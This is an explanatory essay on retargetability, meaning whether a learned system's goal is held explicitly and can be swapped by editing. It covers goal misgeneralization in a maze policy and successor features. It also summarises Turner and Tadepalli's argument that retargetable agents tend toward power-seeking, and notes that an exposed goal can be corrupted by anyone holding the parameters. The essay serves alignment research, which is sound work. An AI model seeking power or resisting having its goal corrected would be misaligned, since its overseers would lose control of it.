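# Retargetability and explicit goals in learned systems

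## The claim and the background it needs

Retargetability is the range of new goals that someone can give a finished system by editing it, and how well the system then pursues them. A goal here is an outcome that a system brings about from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. By this definition, simple devices can have goals, as can animals and AI systems.

*The Road to Wanting*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes the simplest kind of thermostat. Two thin strips of different metals, welded together, bend as the temperature changes and trip a switch that turns on the heater at 70°F or the air conditioner at 74°F. This keeps the house between those temperatures in most weather. Someone who prefers 65°F can turn a dial to change the temperature at which the strip trips the switch. The same strip, wiring and furnace work for the new setting, as long as it doesn't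 require more heat than the furnace can produce.

The other is a ball in a bowl fixed to a table. The ball settles at the bottom wherever in the bowl it is released, and it rolls back if nudged. But the bowl has no dial for setting where the ball comes to rest. The shape of the whole bowl determines that, so making the ball settle two inches to the left requires reshaping the bowl.

The claim is that whether a person can change a learned system's goal without retraining depends on how the system holds that goal. If the goal is explicit, it is held in an identifiable part that the rest of the system uses, so a person can read it and replace it there. If the goal is diffuse, no single part holds it and it shows only in the behaviour of the whole system, so a person can't read or replace it directly and has to retrain the system.

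*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, describes the contrast in physical terms. It calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can make it head just as reliably for a different end state. A robot that carries a vase to a given spot is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers makes it carry the vase somewhere else. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not retargetable. Flint places a tree between the two, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genetic code in all of its cells at once. The tree doesn't fit neatly into any simple division, because a biologist could point to what encodes its leaf shape, but every cell has its own copy.

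The riskier half of the claim is that no one can redirect a diffuse goal, since a single edit that did so would refute it. If someone unscrews the bowl from the table and tilts it, the ball settles somewhere new, although the bowl's shape hasn't changed. A defender of the claim could reply that the angle of tilt is now an adjustable setting. Whether that reply works depends largely on what counts as a part that the system consults.

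An explicit goal is convenient because a person can change it without knowing how the system will reach it. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, ranks systems by what a person must know to change their behaviour. To change a mechanical clock, the person needs detailed knowledge of its workings and has to rewire it physically. With a thermostat-like circuit, the person only needs to know how to read and write the set point. Living bodies work this way in some respects. *Integrating reflex, feedback, and prediction*, a 2026 paper on the teaching of physiology, uses fever as its main example. In a fever, the mechanisms that detect and correct deviations work as before, but the brain changes the temperature they defend.

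However, an outcome can change without the goal changing. If a thermostat's thermometer sticks at 67°F, below the dial's setting, the heater keeps running and the house overheats because the measurement is wrong, even though the setting is the same. Anyone who edits a more complicated system and sees new behaviour has to ask whether the edit changed the system's goal or only its representation of the world.

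Philosophers dispute whether a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out two traditional signs of goal-directedness: plasticity, which means reaching the end state by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistence, which means adjusting when something threatens to prevent that end state. The marble shows both, and so does a pendulum, but hardly anyone credits them with goals. Bedau tries several extra conditions that might exclude such objects and finds that they fail. Some still admit slightly more complex devices, such as a pendulum with a magnet beneath it. Another excludes a real regulator, the kidneys and muscles that keep the water in mammals' blood near 90%. Levin, by contrast, treats simple feedback circuits as the most primitive goal-seekers, from which richer ones evolved. Retargetability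 does not depend on how this dispute is settled, because the marble's resting place is a clear example of an outcome that no single part holds, whether or not the marble has a goal in the full sense.

### What a trained network is

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a long series of steps called layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the products, usually replaces negative results with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer's results are the output.

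The multipliers are most of the network's parameters. At the start of training they are random, and the output is useless. A training program then runs the network, measures how far the output falls short of what the trainer wants, and works out whether a slight increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the shortfall. It adjusts all the parameters slightly in the directions that help and repeats the process, often millions of times. Nobody writes the skills or a goal into the network by hand. When training stops, the parameters stay fixed.

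State is whatever changes while the system runs. In a network it consists largely of activations, the intermediate results that the layers compute from one input. A new input produces new activations from the same parameters. In networks that process images or maps, the activations at a given layer usually form a stack of grids called channels, like the red, green and blue layers of a digital photograph. Each channel has one number for every position. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations.

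Retraining means running the training loop again, which takes computing time and either examples or a score that expresses the new goal. It also changes parameters that the old skills depend on, so a network can lose abilities. Editing the state avoids these problems. The editor stops the computation partway, overwrites some activations and lets the remaining layers run. To do this, they have to know which activations to overwrite and what values to use.

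### Policies, cellular automata and attractors

Many of the relevant networks are policies trained by reinforcement learning. At each step, a policy receives an observation, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each available move. The training program gives a reward, say one point for reaching a piece of cheese, and adjusts the network's parameters so that moves that led to more reward become more probable. The reward is computed outside the network, and the trained policy can run without it. Rewarding the policy for reaching cheese therefore doesn't guarantee that any part of the network represents the goal of getting the cheese, and researchers have to look inside the network to find such a part if it exists.

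A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each with a little state of its own, which all follow the same rule. The rule computes a cell's next state from its present state and the states of its neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, every cell is either alive or dead, and a live cell with more than three live neighbours dies. No cell has access to the whole grid. In 2020 Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, and three colleagues put a small neural network in the place of the handwritten rule, as Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of 'Game of Life'* recounts. The result was the neural cellular automaton, or NCA. Mordvintsev's network had about 8,000 parameters, and every cell used the same ones. Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *On Growth and Form, and Function*, give the update as a short equation, which in words reads:

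new state of a cell = old state of the cell + f(states of the cell and its neighbours; θ)

Here f is the network and θ (theta) denotes its parameters. The equation separates the states from the parameters, and a person might change either. The states are numbers in the grid that can be overwritten at any step. Training sets the parameters, and changing them changes the rule for every cell at once.

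An attractor is a state, or a small set of states, toward which a system moves from anywhere in a surrounding region, called the attractor's basin. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, and so is the finished picture in an NCA that repairs itself. Flint's example in *The ground of optimization* is a program that computes the square root of two. It keeps a current estimate x and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of 4x(x² − 2), which is the slope of the function (x² − 2)². That function is at its lowest, zero, when x² equals 2. If someone overwrites x with 5 while the program is running, the estimate drifts back to √2. The estimate x is part of the state but does not hold the goal, which is in the 2 that the program subtracts from x². Changing that 2 to 3 makes the same procedure settle on √3.

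If we overwrite x with −1, the estimate converges to −√2 and stays there, because −√2 is a second attractor with its own basin. A push to the state can thus change where a system ends up even though no part of the state holds a goal. But it can only send the system to attractors that already exist, so no value of x will make the unaltered program compute √3. When an experimenter gets a new outcome by disturbing a system, they therefore need to work out whether the disturbance rewrote a stored target or pushed the system into a neighbouring basin.

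### Where the claim comes from

*Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020) introduced a kind of NCA that grows one pattern and regrows it after damage. This standard design uses one set of parameters for each pattern. Hartl and colleagues contrast it with later designs that produce different patterns from the same parameters by changing the state. In 2022, John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that if a trained AI system contains a general-purpose search process, its makers could find that process and point it at a target of their choice. In 2023, Mini and colleagues partly controlled where a maze-solving policy went by overwriting its activations, with no further training.

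These sources differ in the support they can give. Wentworth's proposal is an argument from assumptions about what training produces. The growth models and the maze study are experiments, but on networks far smaller than today's language models.

### Why it matters

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a network remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. For example, the maze-solving policy sometimes goes past the cheese to the corner where the cheese was during training. Behavioural tests can miss this fault because the intended and actual goals may lead to the same actions in every situation tested.

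If a network stored its aim in a known place, a developer could inspect the aim and replace it while keeping the network's skill. This would take much less work than retraining. It would also be more direct, because retraining rewards good behaviour without guaranteeing that the network learns the right aim. The developer would still have to choose a good aim and express it in a form the network can use.

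A goal that is easy for developers to correct is also easy for anyone else with access to corrupt, so its safety depends on who can reach the system. Anyone who walks past a hallway thermostat can change its target temperature. Similarly, when a company publishes a model's parameters, any user with suitable hardware can run the model and overwrite its activations, and someone who stole unpublished parameters could do the same. If the claim holds, a diffuse goal would be harder to change, for its developers as much as for anyone else. A person with the parameters, suitable data and enough computing power could still retrain the model.

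## What it means for a goal to be readable, locatable, separable and swappable

A thermostat's owner can read the target temperature on the dial, point to the part that holds it, change it without damaging the furnace, and expect the house to reach the new temperature. In learned systems, these four properties don't always occur together.

A goal is readable if an observer can infer it from the system's internals. It is locatable if someone can point to what carries it, which might be a memory register, a channel or a pattern across many activations. It is separable if it can be changed by any means, including further training, while the system's skills stay intact. It is swappable if someone can replace it by an edit alone and the system then pursues the new goal competently. Swapping a system's goal is the same as retargeting the system.

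Two equations express the difference between explicit and diffuse goals. A system with an explicit goal follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g; θ)

and a system with a diffuse goal follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t); θ)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, f is the procedure that computes the next state, θ is the parameters, and g is the goal, which f reads at every step. Technically, g is part of the state or the input, but it has its own symbol because it normally stays fixed while the rest of the state changes. A system without g still ends up somewhere, as determined by f and θ together.

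### A walker on ten squares

A simple example is a walker on a row of squares numbered 1 to 10. Wherever it starts, it goes to square 3 and stays there. One way to build it is with a goal register, a memory cell that contains the number 3. The walker steps right if its square's number is lower than the number in the register, steps left if it is higher, and otherwise stays. To send the walker to square 8, someone replaces the 3 in the register with an 8 and leaves the stepping rule unchanged.

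Another way is to give the walker a table with one move for each square. The ten moves are its parameters, and the walker has no register.

| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves for goal 3 | right | right | stay | left | left | left | left | left | left | left |
| Moves for goal 8 | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | stay | left | left |

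The table walker takes the same steps as the register walker from every starting square, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But moving the table walker's goal to 8 means changing the entries for squares 3 to 8, six of the ten. In general, shifting the goal by d squares changes d + 1 entries, so the edit can become very long on a longer row, while the register edit is still a single number.

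An incomplete edit to the table can add a second attractor or leave the walker with no place to stop. Changing only the entry for square 8, to "stay", means that a walker that starts on 8, 9 or 10 ends at 8, while a walker that starts anywhere else still ends at 3. Changing only the entry for square 3, to "right", makes the walker step back and forth between 3 and 4 forever.

Still, a person who understands the pattern can give the table walker a new goal without retraining it, by writing out the correct table for square 8 in a few seconds. A short program could do the same for any square. For a system this small, we can prove that the edit must change at least six entries, because only one table leads to square 8 from everywhere. Nobody has such a proof for a typical trained network, so a small edit might exist that no one has found. The "cannot" in the claim about diffuse goals should therefore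 mean "no small edit is known".

The program that rewrites the table also raises the question of where the system ends. A user types in one number, and the program changes the six entries. The program and table together have a goal register, although the table alone has none.

### Finding an edit and applying it

An edit takes two kinds of work. Finding it means learning which numbers to change and what values to give them, and applying it means making the change. With a labelled register, both take very little work. With the table, anyone who understands the pattern can find the edit easily but then has six entries to change. If the register were one unlabelled number among a large network's activations, applying the edit would still mean changing one number, but finding it could take a long series of experiments.

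Retraining is another way to find an edit that changes a system's goal, using computation and examples in place of understanding. Afterwards, someone can save the difference between the old and new parameters and add it to any copy of the original network within seconds. An edit that is easy to apply is therefore poor evidence that a system has an explicit goal. The work needed to set a different goal is more informative. An engineer who has found the register can send the walker to any of the ten squares with almost no further work, while a trainer who has only a saved difference that leads to square 8 has to retrain the network to reach square 5. The advantage of an explicit goal grows with the number of different goals that someone wants the system to pursue.

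### How the properties come apart

Small changes to the walker produce almost any combination of the four properties.

| Walker | Readable | Locatable | Separable | Swappable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register with a plain number | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Table of moves, pattern understood | yes | no | no | yes |
| Register in an unknown code | no | yes | yes | yes, by copying |
| Register, but the walking rule works only for 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
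| Network that retrains easily, with no known edit | no | no | yes | no |

An observer can read the table walker's goal by finding the square where the rightward and leftward moves meet, although no single entry contains it. The goal is not separable from the walker's skill, because the same entries encode both. Anyone who rewrites the entries to send the walker to square 8 has to specify the route as well as the destination.

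Suppose the number 71 in the coded register stands for square 3 and nobody has the key. An engineer who sees an identical walker heading for square 8 can copy its register into the first walker, which will then go to square 8 too. The engineer can swap the goal this way without being able to read it, but only for a goal that another walker already has.

Learned systems can fail in the same way as the register whose rule works only for 3. Its equation contains g, and anyone can overwrite g with 8, but the walker then freezes or wanders because f never learned to handle any other value. Training on a single goal does not reward a network for learning to pursue others. Some designs, such as the reinforcement-learning method called successor features, address this by learning what tends to follow from a course of action separately from how desirable the results are.

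A goal can also be readable in a place where editing it has no effect. Suppose the walker has a display that shows the number 3, but the walking rule never uses it. Overwriting the display would not change how the walker moves. Similarly, a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations, may pick up numbers that later layers don't use. Even when a causal test locates a fact in a language model, the result does not predict how well an edit there will work.

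### Kirsh on explicit information

Philosophers and cognitive scientists debated explicit representation long before anyone edited the activations of a maze-solving network. David Kirsh's 1990 paper is one of the main attempts to define it. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, explains that Kirsh begins with words on a page. A word has a definite place and a definite meaning, keeps that meaning when someone moves it, and is understood immediately by anyone who reads the language. Kirsh doubts that these properties carry over directly to mental contents, and replaces them with conditions about use. Symbols must be easy to separate from one another and easy to identify, and the system must be able to read them in constant time, meaning that reading takes no longer as the store of information grows. A symbol's explicit content then depends on the processes it sets off in constant time.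 On this view, explicitness depends more on how fast a system can use information than on how visible the information is in the system's structure.

The register passes this test because reading it takes one look-up whether the row has ten squares or a million. With a million squares, someone who checks the table square by square might need a million look-ups to find the goal. A search that starts in the middle and halves the remaining stretch each time needs about twenty, but that number also grows with the row. However, the table is more explicit than the register about moves, even though it leaves the goal implicit. It gives the next move from square 6 directly, whereas the register walker has to work it out by comparing two numbers.

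Steiner objects that ease of access is a fact about the system's abilities, not about whatever carries the information. Some information in the brain has its own physical form and affects behaviour but is available only to one specialised module. An account based on ease and variety of use would deny that this information is explicit. Steiner also objects that such an account treats information a system could use the same way as information it is using now.

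The objection about modules is serious for retargeting because the system's access to its goal differs from an editor's. An outsider might easily overwrite a goal that only one module consults, and researchers might search for years without finding a goal that a network uses instantly at every step. Kirsh's test would be a better guide to retargetability if it also measured how quickly an editor could find and use the information.

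Steiner's definition requires a distinct physical structure whose function at that moment is to carry the information. The structure may be spread over many units, and those units may also help carry other information. Steiner rules out only the case where exactly the same units carry two pieces of information at the same time.

### Removing one belief at a time

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, say that everyday thinking about minds treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Some older computer models of memory work this way. They store each proposition as a separate node linked to the concepts it involves, so a programmer can delete one proposition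 without changing the others.

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly judged that cats have legs, which was not among its training examples. The researchers then trained Network B in the same way, adding one proposition, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and nobody could pick out the part of Network B that held the extra proposition. Each proposition was spread over many parameters, which also helped to store other propositions.

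Ramsey and colleagues wanted to show that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as people ordinarily think of them do not exist. By the same test, a network's goal is diffuse if no one can add, remove or replace it without disturbing everything else.

But the comparison between the networks shows only that training changed many numbers when it added a fact. A much smaller change to Network A might have added the same fact. Ramsey and colleagues consider a version of this objection, using the example of a word processor that scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory. Someone inspecting the memory would struggle to locate the sentence, but a person who knew enough about the system could erase it and no other. They concede that their networks might contain a hidden code of this kind and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they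 reply that whoever proposes such a code has to show that it is likely. Applied to goals, this is again a claim that no small edit is known.

Two quantities stored in the same activations can still be edited separately. Suppose a walker has two activations, a and b. Their sum is its goal and their difference, a − b, is its speed. With a = 2 and b = 1, the goal is square 3 and the speed is 1. Adding 2.5 to both gives a = 4.5 and b = 3.5, so the goal becomes square 8 and the speed remains 1. The goal and the speed overlap completely, which Steiner's definition would rule out, but an editor who knows about the sum can still change the goal by itself. The carrier here is a direction, a fixed proportion in which to change several activations together. Only experiments can settle whether a real network stores its goal this way.

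*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* argues that even if a network doesn't support the everyday picture of beliefs, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs. Tables and chairs exist even though quantum physics leaves them out of its basic inventory. The same caution applies to goals. No part of the table walker holds the number 3, but it returns to square 3 after every push.

### Retargetability as a pattern of outcomes

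The word "retargetable" also has a formal definition that doesn't involve storage. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any procedure that takes a setting and gives a probability for each outcome. The setting, which they call a parameter, can be something other than a number fixed by training, such as a list of how much an agent values each outcome or the reward function that someone supplies to a training program.

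Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, or he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. Let A be the death and B the pair of endings with fruit. A procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ, such as exchanging the values of death and the cherry, for which the following holds for every setting s:

if P(A | s) > P(B | s), then P(B | φ·s) > P(A | φ·s)

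P(A | s) is the probability of an ending in A under setting s, and φ·s is the setting after the exchange. In words, the same exchange turns every setting that favours death into one that favours fruit.

A stronger version of the definition requires n permutations whose results never coincide. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, under this version, at least n times as many rearrangements of any setting favour B as favour A. For example, there are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings. An agent that always picks the ending it values most will pick death in two of them and a fruit in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli argue from such counts that, under most settings, retargetable agents will stay alive and keep their options open. They regard this behaviour as a form of seeking power.

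The definition counts some procedures as retargetable even though nobody could steer them. A procedure that ignores its setting and picks an ending at random gets fruit two times out of three. No setting makes death more likely than fruit, so the procedure meets the condition automatically. A procedure that always picks death can't be steered either, but it does not count as retargetable.

In their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, not of the trained policy. The two can differ greatly, as the walker shows. Suppose a training program takes ten different rewards, one for each square, and produces a table of moves that leads to the square with the highest reward. If that is square 3, swapping its reward with that of any other square makes the program produce a walker that goes elsewhere. The program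 is retargetable away from square 3 by nine permutations, but every walker it produces has a diffuse goal. Using this flexibility requires running the training again, so it doesn't help someone who has only the finished walker.

### Testing for a goal from outside

Animal psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation to find out whether behaviour depends on a goal without looking inside the animal. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, typically by letting the rat eat it and fall ill, and later put the rat back with the lever. The rat should press less if its pressing depends on what it expects to get and how much it now wants it, but should carry on if the sight of the lever simply triggers a press. The lever delivers no food during the test, so the rat can't learn then that pressing now brings something unpleasant.

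Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, added a control for the possibility that an ill or wary rat presses less regardless of what food it expects. Their hungry rats received two foods, one for pressing a lever and another regardless of what they did. In one experiment the foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group acquired an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group. A further test, in which the rats could learn to press again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

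Pressing the lever had never brought the rats a food they disliked, so they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. This is good evidence that the value of the outcome was separable from the skill of pressing, and the test required no knowledge of the rat's brain. It does not show where the brain holds that value, or that anyone could swap in a new goal, since the rats gave up an activity and did not have to pursue anything else. The experimenters did no new training with the lever, but they changed the food's value by giving the rats a new experience, which is a kind of training.

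Long practice can remove this sensitivity. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1982 experiment by Adams in which some rats made 100 rewarded presses and others made 500. After the food was devalued, only the rats with 100 presses pressed less. The others pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. A natural interpretation is that behaviour which once depended on a goal had become more like a table of moves, and that an observer would not have noticed the change during training.

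The kind of practice also matters. Klossek and colleagues trained 42 children aged three and four to touch two butterfly pictures on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half the children saw both pictures together and could choose, while the rest saw one at a time. The experimenters then devalued one cartoon by showing it repeatedly until it lost its appeal, and tested the children without playing any clips. Those who had trained with a choice preferred the picture for the other cartoon. The rest showed no such preference, although both groups had seen about the same number of clips. Similarly, rats that choose between actions with different rewards can remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training.

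The effect of overtraining is less dependable than the 1982 result suggests. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* refers to a long series of replications in animals, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions did not become habits even after extensive training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol were still sensitive to its devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though individual animals varied. The evidence in people is weaker still. A 2009 experiment found the effect, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits, some of them in attempts to repeat that experiment. Two later replications by other groups also failed.

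Some researchers explained the later failures by supposing that people form habits within a single day, so more practice makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that the devaluation hadn't always worked. The earlier experiments devalued a snack by having people eat their fill of it, but some participants may still have wanted it, perhaps to take home. The new experiment used money, and the devalued outcome meant a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habit-like behaviour than one day, and most students adjusted to the change. The devaluation tended to have worked poorly for those who didn't adjust, and a reanalysis of the earlier data found the same pattern. Many people who appeared to be acting from habit were probably still pursuing a goal that the experimenters had failed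 to change. Similarly, if an edit to a network has no effect on its behaviour, the network may have no explicit goal, or the edit may have missed it.

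## Goals kept apart by design or by training

The easiest way to know where an agent holds its goal is to build the agent with a dedicated place for it. A goal-conditioned agent receives the goal as an input alongside its observations, so one network can pursue many goals.

Such agents usually rely on a value function, written Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. It gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. In 2015 Tom Schaul and three colleagues at DeepMind added the goal as a third input, which gives Q(s, a, g). *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) explains that, in training, each possible goal g has its own reward function. Every episode starts with a state and a goal. The goal stays the same throughout the episode, and the network receives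 it along with the current state at every step.

An earlier system, Horde, learned a separate value function for each goal. A single function can apply what it learns about one goal to similar ones, and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Schaul's version generalises well to new goals. The survey also describes a way to make training much more efficient. If an agent sets out for one place and ends up in another, the trainer can relabel the episode as a successful attempt to reach the second place.

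*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a design in which the network processes the goal separately at first:

Q(s, a, g) = h(u(s, a), v(g))

Here u turns the state and action into one list of numbers, v turns the goal into another, and h combines the two lists into an estimate of value. Anyone can give this agent a new goal by changing g, but the agent may perform poorly if the goal is unlike any in training.

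### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the goal from the rest of the value function more completely. They assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of what happens in that step:

r = φ · w

The list φ (phi) contains the features, and the list w gives the value of each one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. For an animal, the features might be food eaten and water drunk, and w would change as the animal became hungry or thirsty.

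The value of an action is the expected sum of the discounted rewards that follow it. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the features of the next three steps, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen, then

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + …]

Every term contains the same w, so we can take it outside the brackets:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + …] · w = ψ(s, a) · w

The successor features, ψ (psi), predict how much of each feature the agent will get, discounted for delay, if it takes action a now and then follows its usual policy. The goal appears only in w.

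Suppose the animal can go left or right, and its predictions for food and water are ψ(left) = (0.9, 0.1) and ψ(right) = (0.2, 0.8). If it wants only food, w is (1, 0). Going left is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and going right is worth 0.2, so it goes left. To make it seek water, we replace w with (0, 1). Left is now worth 0.1 and right 0.8, so it goes right. The predictions haven't changed, and no training has taken place. We can also mix the two goals or reverse them. If both weights are positive, the animal goes left whenever the weight on food is larger, and if w is (−1, 0), it avoids food by going right.

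However, ψ describes what happens under a policy the agent learned for an old goal. Suppose a side door on the left leads to a spring. An animal that went through the door would get 0.95 units of water, but this one has always walked past it to the food, so it still predicts 0.1 units of water on the left. When we set w to (0, 1), it goes right and gets 0.8. The edit has changed the goal correctly, but the animal's predictions leave out the best route to it.

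Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing predictions for several old policies. The agent calculates the value of each available action under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value under any of them. They call this generalised policy improvement. If our animal also had a policy that used the side door, that policy's prediction for going left might be (0.1, 0.95). Going left would then be worth 0.95 to a thirsty animal, so it would go left and find the spring.

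They prove that the combined policy can't do much worse than any of the old ones at the new goal. If every stored estimate is within ε (epsilon) of the true value, then for every state and action

Q(combined policy) ≥ Q(best old policy) − 2ε / (1 − γ)

If the estimates are exact, the last term disappears, and the combined policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the best old one. It can be better than all of them if different old policies are best in different states. But the guarantee is weak if all the old policies are bad at the new goal.

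A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible policy for the new goal. The shortfall is at most

2 / (1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length that the feature list can have and d is the distance from the new w to the nearest w for which the agent has learned a policy. Let γ be 0.9, φ_max be 1 and the estimates be exact. For a new goal at a distance of 0.1, the shortfall is at most 2. The swap from (1, 0) to (0, 1) covers a distance of about 1.41, so if the agent has only the food policy, the theorem allows a shortfall of 28. With these numbers, no policy's value can be above 10 or below −10, so a limit of 28 rules out nothing. The theorem gives useful assurance only for goals fairly close to ones the agent has already learned.

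In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent crossed four rooms, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones, and the value of each kind of object changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such changes, an agent using successor features earned more than twice the average return of one using a rival method that also reused old policies. The agent kept learning after each change, so the result reflects how quickly it adapted as well as how well changing its goal worked.

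In a purer test, researchers defined twelve target positions for a simulated robot arm and trained it on four of them. As it learned those four, it also improved at reaching the other eight, for which it had no specialised policy. The researchers chose a target by putting a 1 in its place in w and zeros elsewhere. The test was easier than it sounds because the twelve features were the negative distances to the twelve targets, so the arm had a built-in measure of success for every target, including the eight it was not trained on.

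Someone has to choose or learn features that can express the goals people will later want. If the animal's features are only food and water, no setting of w will make it seek warmth. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to goals that the features can't express exactly.

### Planning toward a picture

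An agent can avoid relying on old policies by predicting the results of actions it has never tried. V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, does this for a robot arm. Its first stage of training used more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the next stage, in which the researchers added a second network with about 300 million parameters and trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict how the scene would change after a given movement. The training used no rewards and no labels for what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded.

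The user sets a goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system converts this picture and the current camera image into lists of numbers called z_g and z. It then looks for the actions that minimise

‖P(actions; s, z) − z_g‖

where P predicts what the camera will show after the actions, s is the position of the arm, and the bars stand for the total difference between the two lists. The search begins with 800 random candidates, keeps the best, samples more like them and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the chosen action, looks again and plans afresh. Each action takes about 16 seconds to plan.

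The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a network that also takes a goal image as input but outputs movements without planning. They trained Octo further on the full set of robot recordings, of which V-JEPA 2 used 62 hours. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
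|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Both systems have a goal that anyone can replace, yet Octo usually fails to handle objects. When the researchers put a different video model, Cosmos, into the same kind of planner, the system reached the right position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object. An explicit goal makes a system easy to redirect, but its competence at the new goal has to come from something else, in this case accurate predictions.

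For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also divided the work into stages for V-JEPA 2. They gave it three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, and finally in place. The system worked toward the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. Without such help, prediction errors build up over a long plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. The system is also sensitive to camera position, and the researchers manually tried several positions before finding one that worked well.

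### When training separates the parts

In all these systems, a designer decided in advance where the goal would go. Biologists have studied the related question of why evolution so often produces bodies and brains made of distinct parts, or modules. Networks that evolve in computer simulations usually don't have this structure. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions vastly outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modularity, because some new connection between the modules nearly always improves performance. A similar objection to explicit goals in AI is that training favours collections of specialised heuristics.

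In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that changing goals could favour modularity. They evolved small neural networks whose input was a grid four pixels wide and two high. One task was to report whether both the left and right sides contained certain kinds of pattern, and the other was to report whether at least one side did. Networks that evolved with only the first task did not develop separate modules. When the task switched back and forth every few generations, the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. Only the final part had to change when the task did.

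These networks classify patterns and don't return to an outcome after a disturbance, so they have goals only in a loose sense. They had no input indicating which task applied. Each switch between tasks required more evolution, which changed the parameters of the final part. In the terms used for the walker, the task became separable from the skill of recognising patterns, but nobody showed that it was swappable. By contrast, an agent trained on several visible targets has to register the current one somewhere in its state.

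The result has proved hard to reproduce. A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, reports in the *Introduction* to its project on modularity that its attempt mostly failed. The networks stayed tangled whether or not the task changed, across many mutation rates, population sizes and methods of selection. The team used a simpler selection method than Kashtan and Alon and did not attempt their second experiment, which used logic circuits. It suggested that repeated switching between the same two tasks might favour tangled networks that handle that particular switch well. If so, a long series of new tasks with the same sub-tasks would be a better way to produce modules. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can be absent in other types of network.

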